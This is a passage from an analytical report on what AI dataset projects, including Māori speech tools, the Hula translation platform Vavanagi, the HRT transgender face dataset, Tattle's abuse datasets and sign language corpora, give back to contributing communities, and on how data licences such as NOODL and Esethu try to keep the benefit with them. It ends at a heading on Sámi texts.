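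Keegan recruited Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, as the speaker. She first read from books, which gave 4.5 hours of speech, and then recorded lists of sentences and rare words supplied by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. The cleaned recordings totalled 7 hours and 45 minutes. Developers commonly suggest hundreds of hours for a text-to-speech system, but Eng left the model with somewhat less to learn by converting the text into a phonetic transcription before training. This matters in Māori because vowel length alone can distinguish words, as in *keke* ("cake") and *kēkē* ("armpit"). Eng chose Piper from three open-source designs. It can run on a computer with no internet connection, so a tribe could use the voice without sending anything to a foreign company.

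The figures in IEEE Spectrum's report need some interpretation.

- The amount of speech is plausible, but Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* says developers recorded about ten hours a day, or roughly 2,200 sentences. Ten hours of finished speech would exceed the whole dataset, so that figure probably includes pauses and repeated takes.
- The word error rate is 6.78 per cent. For a synthetic voice, this usually shows how often a transcriber, human or machine, fails to recover the original words. It says little about whether the voice sounds natural or has the right accent. A professional evaluator rated both naturalness and pronunciation, but the article does not give the ratings.
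- Sixty-eight fluent speakers tried to tell Katipa's real voice from the synthetic one and were right 65 per cent of the time. If half the clips were real, guessing would give 50 per cent. A score of 65 is what listeners would get if they could tell for sure in three cases out of ten and guessed in the rest. The copy is good, but people can often detect it.
- The report also credits Te Hiku's software with 92 per cent accuracy in Māori and 82 per cent in bilingual speech. The same figures appear in Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, which NVIDIA published. NVIDIA supplies the technology, so this is not an independent check.

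Google helped to pay for the work. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), the company offered Keegan an unsolicited gift for "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies", with no restrictions. Keegan says Google claimed no ownership, and the money let him pay Katipa fairly and employ Eng and language experts. The university says the sum was substantial but that it cannot disclose the amount. Keegan was grateful, but he argued that Māori cannot rely on a large foreign company to save their language. An unrestricted gift lets the recipients set their own aims, but the company need not give again.

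The return to the wider community is still mostly a plan. In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months, but early in 2026 it was still in testing, though close to public release. By May 2026 it was ready for use, but Keegan had decided against releasing it publicly. He says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down to her. He was discussing guardianship with her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, had donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which somebody will have to pay for them.

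### Google Maps and the Māori word list

Tukaki's *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026) reported in early July that Google was about to launch a voice with better Māori pronunciation. The headline overstates what the voice does. It speaks English with a New Zealand accent and pronounces Māori place names correctly, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, but it doesn't give directions in Māori.

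Google worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, and used public data on place names from the New Zealand Geographic Board. The commission will initially be guardian of the Māori lexicon, the word list used for the voice. Google says it plans in the long term to set up a group of custodians so that Māori academics, researchers and communities can use and benefit from the data.

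Correct pronunciation is a real return to people who hear their towns' names mispronounced every day, and the commission's chief executive, Ngahiwi Apanui-Barr, sees it as a first step towards the stories behind the names. But Google describes the guardianship as covering only the word list, not the voice or the app. The commission is also a national public body, and regions may disagree about which pronunciation is correct. One of Google's examples is Whangārei, a northern city where, according to Te Hiku's specialists, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h". If the list holds only one pronunciation for each name, drivers may learn one that local elders do not use.

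### Vavanagi and the Hula language

Hula has about 10,000 speakers, mainly on the coast of Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Members of a Hula language group on WhatsApp were discussing whether AI could speed up a long-running translation of the Bible, which would require a collection of English sentences with Hula translations. One member, who had technical skills but was not a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build a platform for collecting them.

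*Vavanagi* describes a platform where an administrator uploads English sentences, members translate them and can add voice recordings, and reviewers check the results for clarity, consistency and cultural fit. The reviewers, who already ran the WhatsApp group, send problem entries back with comments instead of rejecting them. By the time of the paper, 77 translators and four reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs containing 9,556 different Hula words. Translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91 per cent of sentences on first submission.

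The project spent less than $20 on technology. Members who live in cities each put 10 to 100 kina into a prize pool, which pays translators 0.10 kina a sentence. Most of the translators live in the village. The average translator has done about 157 sentences, which would earn about 16 kina. At one sentence a minute, the rate would be 6 kina an hour, but the paper does not report how long the work takes. The payments are small, but they move money from city members to village speakers, and the translators' own community set the rate.

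The platform has not yet given Hula speakers a translation or speech tool, only a collection of data for building one. The team plans to train a translation model, then speech recognition, and eventually develop an app for use in markets. Translators still have to type, which discourages elders who are less used to writing Hula, so the team also plans a voice-only version. All the sentences are translated from English, which is one of Te Hiku's complaints about FLEURS, although here Hula speakers do the translating and check one another's work. The data is stored in Firebase, a Google database. Te Hiku built its own platforms partly because it believes that uploading data to services such as Google's gives up rights over it. Using Firebase kept Vavanagi's costs low, but it leaves the community dependent on a company whose terms it cannot set.

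The paper that presents Vavanagi also introduces a five-level scale of community involvement and puts Vavanagi at the top. One of the paper's three authors belongs to the Hula community, and the other two work at the University of Melbourne. The scale ranks projects by who started, designed and runs them and who controls the data. These are good criteria, but none concerns benefit, so a project can reach the top level before speakers have anything they can use.

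### Setting the projects side by side

| Project | Who set the aim? | What came back? | Who chose it? | Who controls later use? | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | OpenAI | A free model | OpenAI | Anyone with a copy of the model; only OpenAI has the data | Yes, with many errors in Māori |
| Te Hiku | Te Hiku staff, on a path set by elders | Transcription, a synthetic voice, funding | Te Hiku, guided by five iwi | Te Hiku, as guardian | Yes; the new pronunciation tool was still in development in 2025 |
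| Waikato voice | Keegan | Pay for the speaker, a dialect voice | Keegan | Keegan's team, until the iwi talks finish | The pay did; tribal guardianship was still under discussion in May 2026 |
| Google Maps voice | Google | Better pronunciation of place names | Google, with the commission | Google; the commission guards the word list | The rollout has begun; a wider group of custodians is only planned |
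| Vavanagi | Members of a Hula language group | Small payments, a collection of sentences | The same members | The community, on Google's servers | These did; translation and speech tools are only planned |

Te Hiku has the strongest record because it had a local purpose before it had the technology and has delivered tools that speakers can use. Whisper does worst on choice and control, although it gave people a working product sooner than the Waikato voice or Vavanagi did. Community control seems to have slowed the Waikato voice and Vavanagi, but both also had tiny teams and far less money than OpenAI, so control may not be the cause.

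Almost all the evidence comes from the organisations themselves or from interviews with their staff. They report hours, sentences and error rates, which are easy to measure, but say much less about how many people use the tools or whether anyone speaks more Māori or Hula as a result. Vavanagi's team did survey eight translators, but asked them how easy the platform was to use. Te Hiku could ask some of its roughly 2,500 contributors what they hoped for when they recorded their voices, and whether they got it.

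## What have dataset projects returned to queer, disabled and other marginalized groups?

The Māori and Hula projects could work through tribes, a language commission or a group of speakers who already knew one another. Many marginalized groups have nothing similar. No council can sign an agreement for all the transgender people who post videos on YouTube, or for every woman in India who receives abuse online. In one notorious case, the researchers gave nothing back. A team that does want to give something back has to deal with individuals, whose wishes may differ from those of the people it never meets.

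### A face dataset made from transition videos

In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, announced the HRT Transgender Dataset. Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) can change a person's face, and Ricanek wanted face recognition programs to still recognize people after these changes. His team took still images from YouTube videos by 38 trans people. The videos, known as "transition timelines", show the effects of a year or more of treatment. Many trans people made them because other trans people could find little such information elsewhere. Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes* (2022), put the dataset at over a million images, while Kayser-Bril, in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives about 10,000.

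Ricanek said publicly that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border undetected. Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, call this fear ludicrous and link it to an old stereotype of trans people as deceivers. A better argument for the research is that a border system may wrongly stop a traveller whose passport photograph predates treatment. But a program that can match faces from before and after treatment can also expose someone's past to an employer, a stalker or the police. Trans people might disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk, and Ricanek's team did not ask them.

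Journalists criticized the dataset in 2017, and Ricanek defended how his team had handled it. Keyes and Austin then used North Carolina's public records law to obtain about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 and followed the links to the data.

| Ricanek's public account | What the emails and files showed |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse | Every video the auditors could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which barred reuse elsewhere |
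| The team tried to contact the people in the videos | The auditors found no record of this, and a team member wrote in 2015 that the subjects had not agreed in writing |
| Other researchers received only links to the videos | A Dropbox folder held the complete video files |
| The team stopped sharing the data in 2014 | Researchers obtained access as late as 2017, and the folder was still open without a password in April 2021 |

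The missing records are weak evidence on their own, because the team collected the videos in 2011 and 2012 and the university lost most emails from before 2014 when it changed computer systems. The 2015 email is much stronger evidence. Ricanek did not answer the auditors' questions, so they could not report his explanation.

The team approved all 16 requests for the data, which came from 15 institutions in seven countries. Some recipients passed it on, including one who gave it to his students. The few who answered Keyes and Austin said that Ricanek had never asked them to delete their copies. Published papers still show some of the faces before and after treatment. Kayser-Bril writes that only one of the 16 recipients felt uneasy about the data. That recipient was trans and chose not to use it. Many of the others never replied, so their views are unknown.

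The university had not required an ethics review because it saw no risk to the people in the videos. Yet Keyes and Austin could reconstruct 29 of the videos and, in 17 cases, find a name, an email address or another account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, and none replied, perhaps because they were distressed, indifferent or no longer using the email address. The auditors could not offer to remove anyone's data, since nobody could recall the copies.

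Kayser-Bril reports that Ricanek would not do the same again. But Keyes told Kayser-Bril that many computer scientists still think they may use anything public. The trans people in the videos had chosen what to give other trans people, and Ricanek's team used it for a purpose that might harm both groups.

### World Wide Dishes

A team can ask people directly for data and still have little to offer them in return. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at the University of Oxford, started World Wide Dishes, a collection of texts and photographs about food, in October 2023. Systems trained on web pages have little information about many cuisines. For example, one large dataset lists a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries, although each country makes it with different ingredients.

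*The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 170 volunteers helped build the collection. During a month-long campaign in April 2024, they submitted 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The dataset has 372 photographs. Volunteers also recorded each dish's ingredients and utensils, the time of day people eat it and any special occasion for it. They suggested some of these questions.

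A dataset can cover many countries but rely on very few people in some of them. On the project's leaderboard, 22 people had supplied Nigeria's 103 dishes, but four had supplied Algeria's 85 and one person had supplied all 33 from the Philippines. The organisers sensibly did not try to decide which version of a dish was authentic, since one cook's account can be accurate without representing a country.

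"Community ambassadors" from the regions concerned did much of the work, recruiting and helping contributors. They got the organisers to make the website work on slow 2G phone networks and to shorten a consent form that people could read but not understand. They ran WhatsApp groups in local languages and held online office hours. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not get online, an ambassador filled in the form for them. General appeals on social media drew little response, so ambassadors asked friends and relatives one by one.

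The project did not pay contributors because it had no money to do so, and some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking people they knew to work for free. In return, the project named contributors who agreed to be named, and the most active ambassadors became co-authors of the paper. In April 2025 the organisers added two more ambassadors to their team to recognise their work. Most of the co-authors do AI research, so authorship helps their careers, whereas the other volunteers were only named in an appendix.

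Hall and Dalal also invented the case of Thuy, who was at least paid once for her labels. They and their colleagues openly compare what researchers promise with what people get. Ambassadors encouraged volunteers by showing them how badly AI systems depicted their food, and some later worried that this was exploitative. The team rejects the message "participate or be excluded" because better data cannot undo centuries of discrimination. It told volunteers beforehand how much work to expect and what would happen to the data.

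Paying them might not have cost much. If each dish took half an hour, the 765 dishes would have taken about 380 hours. At $13.50 an hour, the fee in an Indian project described below, they would have cost about $5,200, not counting bank charges or the ambassadors' much longer hours. Sending small sums to people in dozens of countries is difficult. But the project received computing support from Google and OpenAI, which suggests that researchers can get computing support more easily than help with paying people.

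Open release also made the data harder to gather. The organisers wanted anyone to be able to use it legally, so every photograph needed a clear licence or the photographer's permission. Many contributors had copied pictures from the web. Ambassadors spent hours explaining the rules, but the team still had to delete submissions, losing some of the knowledge it had set out to collect.

According to *The World Wide recipe* (2024), an earlier paper on the project, the dataset is meant to test and adjust AI models. Contributors will get better pictures of their food only if developers use the dataset. Some benefited sooner, when they realised they did not know how to cook dishes they had grown up eating and phoned their mothers, sisters and grandmothers for recipes. These stories are ambassadors' recollections, because the study did not interview people who were only contributors.

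### Tattle's safety datasets

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India that makes datasets for detecting online abuse and testing whether chatbots respond safely, had money for contributors. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) follows two of Tattle's projects. Chandhiramowuli spent April to December 2024 with the organisation, conducted 12 interviews with staff and contributors, and helped to develop its principles on pay and control. The study is therefore an informed inside account rather than an independent evaluation.

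The first dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Labels record how severe each slur is, whether people use it casually and whom it targets. Tattle paid four feminist media organisations to help, and eight to ten people at a time added entries in weekly one-hour video calls.

For the second project, 23 people wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes to test a chatbot, with a target of 2,000 prompts. They included social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, and many belonged to marginalized communities or worked closely with them. ML Commons, a consortium of companies and academics that sets AI tests, funded the project as a pilot.

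Contributors could change the categories as well as fill them. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work, and proposed "profession" as a new label. They also argued that the second topic should cover sexual violence, not just sex-related crimes, which widened it to include acts the law doesn't punish.

Tattle designed the work to limit the harm of reading abuse. The prompt writers met in groups for six 90-minute workshops, at most once a week, and could open the files only during the workshops. By contrast, the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI had nine-hour shifts. Tattle's prompt writers also had access to trauma counselling. Talking counted as work, so people who disliked typing in shared documents could describe cases while others turned them into prompts.

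The prompt writers earned 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for data work. Fewer people came than Tattle had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money, adding 932 rupees per workshop. Someone who attended all six workshops received 16,392 rupees, or about $183. Total pay for the 23 writers was therefore at most about $4,200, or roughly $2 a prompt, excluding the cost of counselling and staff time.

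That is a small sum for the companies that build chatbots, yet Tattle learned that its bid looked expensive and that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets on these terms. A woman who runs a data-labelling firm told the researchers that new firms quote very low prices to win contracts. Tattle could pay well partly because the project was small, so the pilot does not show that its rates would be viable in the ordinary market.

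Contributors received equal pay, though it did not mean the same to a freelancer as to a professor. Most were satisfied with the amount and said they had joined mainly for the cause. One engineering professor compared the pay to "a gift or a prize", but added that people without a salary might see it differently. An author and policy consultant who had previously worked with Tattle declined to join because the fee was too low.

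Tattle chose online abuse as its subject and then invited people who knew about it, but these contributors did not always share its priorities. Some journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. Contributors cared about online abuse mostly as part of domestic violence, caste violence and attacks on queer people.

Tattle has to decide whether social media platforms should get the slur list free, pay for it or not have it at all, and whether contributors should share any income. Most of the contributors interviewed left the decision to Tattle. When pressed, they leaned towards letting platforms use the data, even for free, if it might protect women and queer and trans people. One called this unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Another, who had worked with Tattle as a researcher, wanted more independence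 and control over the licence.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that better datasets cannot repair the harm unless the people affected can hold companies to account. They are right about the limits of the data, because contributors cannot make a platform use the list or report whether abuse fell. But if communities are to define the benefit, researchers should take seriously a preference for giving the data away. That preference is weak as consent, though, because contributors saw no realistic alternative.

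### What queer researchers wanted beyond bias bounties

Tattle's contributors mostly left the question of control to others, but participants in a 2022 workshop run by Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers, wanted more control themselves. The workshop was about bias bounties, in which a company invites the public to find biased or harmful behaviour in its system, scores each report with its own rubric and may award prizes. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's 2021 bounty and thought its rubric missed common harms to queer people.

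Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023), in *Bound by the Bounty*, describe two three-hour sessions at a conference on fairness in computing. Nine teams of about three to five people took part, six in person and three online. The organisers had hoped for a better rubric. The teams also questioned whether companies should run the bounties and whether some of the systems should exist. Their requests included:

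- a say before a company builds a system, including the power to veto it;
- a role for trusted local bodies, such as youth centres, in looking after the data, with companies supplying only the tools;
- protection for people who report harms, since a report can reveal someone's sexuality or expose them to more abuse;
- the freedom to describe their own identity and to change the description later.

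Suppose one fault reveals the sexuality of ten users and another mildly annoys ten thousand. A company that ranks faults by the number of people affected will fix the annoyance first. Participants wanted the scoring rubric to account for history and social context, but they also disagreed with using one fixed scale, because people judge severity differently.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bias bounties can work only if the affected communities own them, but their findings support a weaker claim. Seven of the nine teams discussed how systems misrepresent queer people, while only two discussed who should own a bounty and what incentives companies have. One team thought bounties were a good way to let more people search for bias. A company-run bounty could therefore fix a particular fault, although it is a poor way to decide whether a system should exist.

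The participants were also unusual in that they could attend an academic conference, spoke English and knew enough about AI to criticize it. The organizers did not record how many were queer, although many spoke openly about their identities. The workshop is good evidence of what informed people ask for when asked open questions, but weaker evidence of what queer people in general want.

Community ownership would also need money. Dennler and colleagues mention grants and company-funded prizes, but recognise that funders have their own aims. The researchers suggest treating the work as mutual aid, which people do because it helps their community. This would reduce dependence on companies, but could leave marginalized people testing the safety of commercial products without pay. The workshop's participants were volunteers, and the paper reports no company that agreed to their requests.

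### Sign language data and Deaf leadership

In sign language research, deaf critics object to how researchers choose problems as well as how they collect data. For *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024), Desai, De Meulder and three colleagues reviewed 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on systems that recognise or translate signing. All five are deaf or hard of hearing.

Sixty-four of the papers presented their work mainly as a way to overcome barriers between deaf people and hearing society. The reviewers agree that these barriers are a central part of deaf life, but they object that the field focuses too much on them, often describes deaf people as isolated or deficient, and neglects sign languages as subjects worth studying in their own right. Translation may still be useful, but deaf people already have many ways of dealing with the hearing world, and a new tool will at first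 add only a little to these.

Sign language research often relies on recordings of interpreters rather than of deaf people signing to one another. Three datasets consist entirely of interpreters in television broadcasts, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them. Broadcasts appeal to researchers because there are many hours of them and they often have subtitles. But most interpreters are hearing and have to keep up with speech, so they may sign differently from deaf people in conversation. Deaf viewers have sometimes struggled to understand the interpreters in these broadcasts. A system trained on them may work poorly for deaf users, who would then have to change how they sign to use it.

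Another problem is that about half the papers used glosses, written words that stand for signs, as labels. One popular dataset gives the same gloss, PRESENT, to the sign for a gift and the sign for the current time. A program trained on it learns to predict an English word, so a correct prediction of PRESENT doesn't show that it can tell the two signs apart.

*ASL Citizen* (2023) addresses some of these complaints. It contains short videos of single signs in American Sign Language and is about four times larger than earlier datasets of its kind. Deaf people took part in the project, consented to the use of their videos and were paid. The labels separate signs that share an English word. The dataset is mainly meant for building a dictionary that lets someone perform an unfamiliar sign for a camera and get a list of likely matches, which could help both deaf and hearing learners. But Microsoft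 Research licenses the data on its own terms, according to *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (2024), so contributors were paid but did not gain control over later use.

Two of the five reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, and their review criticizes it as well. The project recruited "fluent" signers from "trusted groups" without saying which groups. It also asked them to copy a model signer instead of using their own sign for each word. Consistent videos make it easier to train a program, but they leave out the variation in everyday signing. Sem-Lex, a similar dataset, counted people as fluent only if they had learned to sign in childhood. Yet 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign late or never. Sem-Lex also discarded signs that were not on its fixed list, which could remove signs that Deaf people of colour use among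 themselves.

*JSL-DC* (2026), a paper on a Japanese Sign Language dataset, reports that Deaf researchers were at the core of the team. Participants received 75,000 yen for performing 5,400 signs, which took 8.7 hours on average, so they earned about 8,600 yen an hour. Four people who stopped early were paid for the signs they had completed. The team chose the most common form of each sign and warns users not to treat the collection as the standard for Japanese Sign Language.

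The project's weak point is that participants cannot fully withdraw their videos. They can have them removed from the team's servers at any time, but the team told them that it cannot delete copies others have downloaded. The release terms let companies as well as academics use the data. Losing control of a recording is a bigger risk for signers than for most people who record their voices. Facial expression is part of sign language grammar, so blurring a signer's face to protect their privacy would also remove some of what they said.

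*Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers explain consent in a sign language, not only in writing. They should state clearly how others may reuse the videos, and whether anyone may turn a contributor's face, body and signing style into a lifelike avatar. The paper also recommends that contributors get fair pay and a share of the benefits when their data help produce commercial products or win major funding. JSL-DC's fee is a one-off payment, which would not increase if a company built a successful product with participants' videos.

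Desai and colleagues want Deaf researchers to lead projects, not just join ones that others have planned. They say hearing teams often invite a deaf colleague when the research is nearly finished. *Deaf in AI* (2025) is by someone who is often the only disabled researcher in the room on large AI and disability projects. *Cripping AI* (2026) cites evidence that misconceptions about sign languages persist even among machine learning experts who have worked on these languages, which supports the case for deaf leadership.

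If every project had to include a deaf researcher, a few people would spend their careers correcting other people's plans, because there are far more projects than deaf researchers. They might also feel that refusing would harm their community. Desai and colleagues therefore ask hearing researchers to hand over public roles, help with accessibility and support deaf researchers' training. They admit that leadership can favour Deaf people who, like themselves, already have education and influence. Training takes longer than paying someone for a day of filming, but it gives more deaf people the chance to decide what the next dataset is for.

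## Can a data licence keep the benefit with the community?

A team cannot recall copies of a dataset, as with the Japanese Sign Language videos, so anyone who wants to set conditions must do it before release, usually in a licence. A licence is a rights holder's permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) quotes a seventeenth-century English judge who wrote that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A rights holder can therefore set almost any condition, but none of them bind someone whose use is lawful without the licence.

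### What an open licence gives away

Creative Commons, a nonprofit, writes standard licences that anyone can attach to their own work. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that these licences dominate releases of African language data.

| Licence | What users must do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Nothing | No limits |
| CC BY | Credit the source | No limits on purpose |
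| CC BY-SA | Credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms | Put adapted versions under stricter terms |
| CC BY-NC | Credit the source | Use the data commercially |
| CC BY-ND | Credit the source | Share altered versions |

"Open licence" usually means one of the first three. These give everyone permission in advance to use the data for any purpose, so a company can train a model on it and sell the model without contacting the speakers. The provider can later stop distributing the dataset but cannot withdraw permission from users who keep to the terms. A non-commercial licence limits the purpose but applies to every user alike, so it bars commercial use by a two-person start-up in Nairobi as well as by Google.

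Okorie and Omino, law scholars in South Africa and Kenya, illustrate the problem with a story based on their conversations with African data scientists, linguists and start-up founders. Four friends and their collaborators spend months building annotated data for 20 African languages. Their funder then applies CC0 to the data. A global technology company uses it in a commercial translation tool that local schools, community centres, start-ups and some of the people who contributed to the data cannot afford.

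The story is a composite, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. A supporter of open data could reply that the start-ups could use the same data to build a cheaper tool. Tarkowski (2026) argues in *An experiment in equitable data licensing* that the company's head start matters because its product can fill the market before local developers have the resources to build anything. This seems right for products that need a lot of computing power, but less so for a small spelling checker that one programmer could write.

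A stewardship licence replaces blanket permission with conditions that a community or its guardian sets. The conditions can depend on the user, the purpose or both.

### Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licences

Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation that built its own speech tools, has a separate licence for each product. Each licence is based on kaitiakitanga, the principle of guardianship.

Contributors first encounter the licence in Rongo, the pronunciation app. Rongo processes recordings on the user's own device and collects nothing unless the user chooses to share. A user who shares appoints Te Hiku Media as guardian of the recording and related data, such as the scores the app gave. Te Hiku may then use the recording to improve its speech models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. It promises to use shared data only for purposes that fit its values and help to revive, preserve and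 promote the language.

Organisations that upload audio to Kaituhi, the transcription tool, remain guardians of their own material, but Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* forbids them to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio with Kaituhi and train a competing system on the transcripts without using any of Te Hiku's recordings.

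The strictest terms cover the Papa Reo API, a service that lets other programs use Te Hiku's software. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the banned uses as surveillance, tracking, building Māori text or speech collections, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. Anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement.

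These licences set no fee and no formula for sharing income. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* makes access depend on whether the applicant's intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku seeks a living language in return, so it may refuse a company that offers a large sum, and it has refused several.

Judging each request lets Te Hiku consider uses that nobody foresaw, but it takes time, and applicants cannot know the answer in advance. Te Hiku Media writes in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to reuse the licence text, though it links to a guide to writing their own.

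### NOODL and the user's country

Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) with colleagues in 2024, aiming to keep the convenience of a standard licence. It sets different terms for richer and poorer countries in a single document, and counts every country as developing unless the World Bank lists it as high-income.

Users in developing countries pay nothing, but they must credit the contributors and put adapted versions under the same licence or a compatible one. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a guide from the Kenyan law centre that helped to draft the licence, adds that anyone who sends the data to a high-income country must verify where the recipient is. Users in high-income countries must first pay a royalty or provide another benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as computing power, training or a role in building the new system.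 Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but regains it by correcting the violation within 30 days.

The payment goes to the provider, which may be a university, so the speakers' share depends on a further agreement. The drafters offer a "split sheet" on which contributors record what each person did and agree on percentages at the start. If a sheet gave 100 speakers 60 per cent between them, a $10,000 royalty would bring each speaker $60, so a community might prefer a shared benefit such as free use of the finished tool.

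In 2025, Maseno University in Kenya became the first to use NOODL, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. It applied the licence to a speech dataset in Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL themselves. In April 2026 it was still the only dataset under the licence. Tarkowski describes no benefit that a foreign user had provided, and says the benefit-sharing terms need more detail and examples. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's report and supported NOODL's development, which makes the report's account of these gaps more persuasive.

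Descriptions of NOODL also differ on sales. Its drafters, Okorie and Omino, write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside those countries, so that communities do not have to buy products made from their own language. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On the drafters' account, a Kenyan start-up could give away a Dholuo voice assistant in Kenya but could not sell it there, where nearly all its customers would be. The start-up would need to know which reading is correct before investing in the product.

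Location is also a crude measure of wealth. China is not classed as high-income, so its largest AI companies owe no benefit, but a student in Berlin would owe one. CIPIT's summary defines the ordinary recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Kenyan doctoral student in London might have to provide a benefit before using recordings of her own language. Okorie and Omino, however, write of users "in or from" Africa, which would include her.

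### Esethu and the isiXhosa recordings

Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, argued during the consultation on NOODL that power also differs within the developing world and that the licence should distinguish Africa from everywhere else. It made that distinction in its own licence, which *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents together with a speech dataset.

Anyone may use an Esethu dataset for research and other non-commercial purposes, under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and sharing on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licensors waive for African companies. A company qualifies as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Under the first test, a foreign corporation might be able to avoid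 the fee by setting up a subsidiary with headquarters in Nairobi.

The agreement also requires all proceeds to pay for new isiXhosa datasets or, if the parties agree, datasets in other African languages. Speakers benefit through paid work on the next collection, so someone who records an hour and is never hired again gets no share of later sales. The rule prevents the licensors from keeping the income as profit, but it also fixes in advance that the community's benefit is more data, which AI researchers value at least as much as speakers do. A workshop report from CIPIT describes community representatives who ensure fair distribution, but they have no role in the extracts of the agreement that Rajab and colleagues publish.

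The first dataset contains 10 hours of speech by eight paid speakers of isiXhosa, four men and four women. They read articles from a South African government magazine, mostly recording on their own laptops. IsiXhosa has about eight million native speakers, but only about 61 hours of speech in the language were already public. Rajab and colleagues used the new recordings to adapt a free multilingual speech model, and its word error rate fell from 35.6 to 31 per cent. The test set had only two speakers and 40 minutes of audio, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

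Rajab and colleagues' stated assumptions do not support their projection that licence income could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year and pay for up to four full-time transcribers. They assume monthly income that starts at 1 per cent of the cost of making the dataset and grows by 20 per cent each quarter. If each new hour costs as much as each of the first ten did, that income would buy 0.3 hours in the first quarter and about 1.6 hours in the whole year. Reaching 893 hours would take roughly 550 times as much money, so the plan depends on many more customers or much higher fees, and the paper reports no sales.

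### How the same user fares under each licence

NOODL and Esethu share an aim but give several users opposite answers. The cases below are invented.

| User | Under NOODL | Under Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| A student in Nairobi | Free | Free |
| A start-up in Nairobi | Free, but it may not be able to sell in Kenya | Free, after signing a commercial agreement |
| A company in Shenzhen | Free | Pays a fee |
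| A student in Berlin | Must provide a benefit first | Free |
| A company in California | Must provide a benefit first | Pays a fee |

Esethu seems the better design for language data because it charges for commercial use but not for research. NOODL's advantage is that the provider can ask for whatever its community wants, whereas Esethu always spends the income on datasets.

### What open releases return

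Masakhane, the volunteer network behind many of the first African translation datasets, mostly chose open licences. Okorie and Omino list four of its projects. Three use CC BY, including a collection of scientific texts in six African languages, and the fourth, MakerereNLP, uses CC BY-SA. A company that builds on the first three has to credit Masakhane but owes it no money, tools or further contact. Under CC BY-SA, the company would also have to share any adapted dataset it published on the same terms.

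Masakhane has also needed permission to use other people's data. Its members were collecting African text online to build translation tools, and relied on JW300, a collection of parallel texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The copyright holder refused permission. *The NOODL license*, a discussion of that licence's origins, traces part of the thinking behind it to this episode. The refusal stopped the people who had asked, while a company that scraped the same pages without asking would have had the text and risked only legal trouble.

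Google's WAXAL, released in early 2026, is far larger than the isiXhosa dataset, with about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in more than 20 African languages, as well as studio recordings for synthetic voices. African institutions, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, collected the recordings and still own them. But the collection's CC BY licence gives up most of the control that usually comes with ownership, so anyone can already use it commercially without paying the owners.

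WAXAL has 125 times as many hours as the isiXhosa dataset, and a speaker whose language had no usable speech data may reasonably care more about the amount of data than about the licence. But the difference in size comes mainly from Google's money. A funder could pay for 1,250 hours and let the collecting institutions release them under NOODL or Esethu, but according to Okorie, whom Tarkowski cites, organisations that pay for African datasets typically require CC0.

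### Sámi texts in large language models

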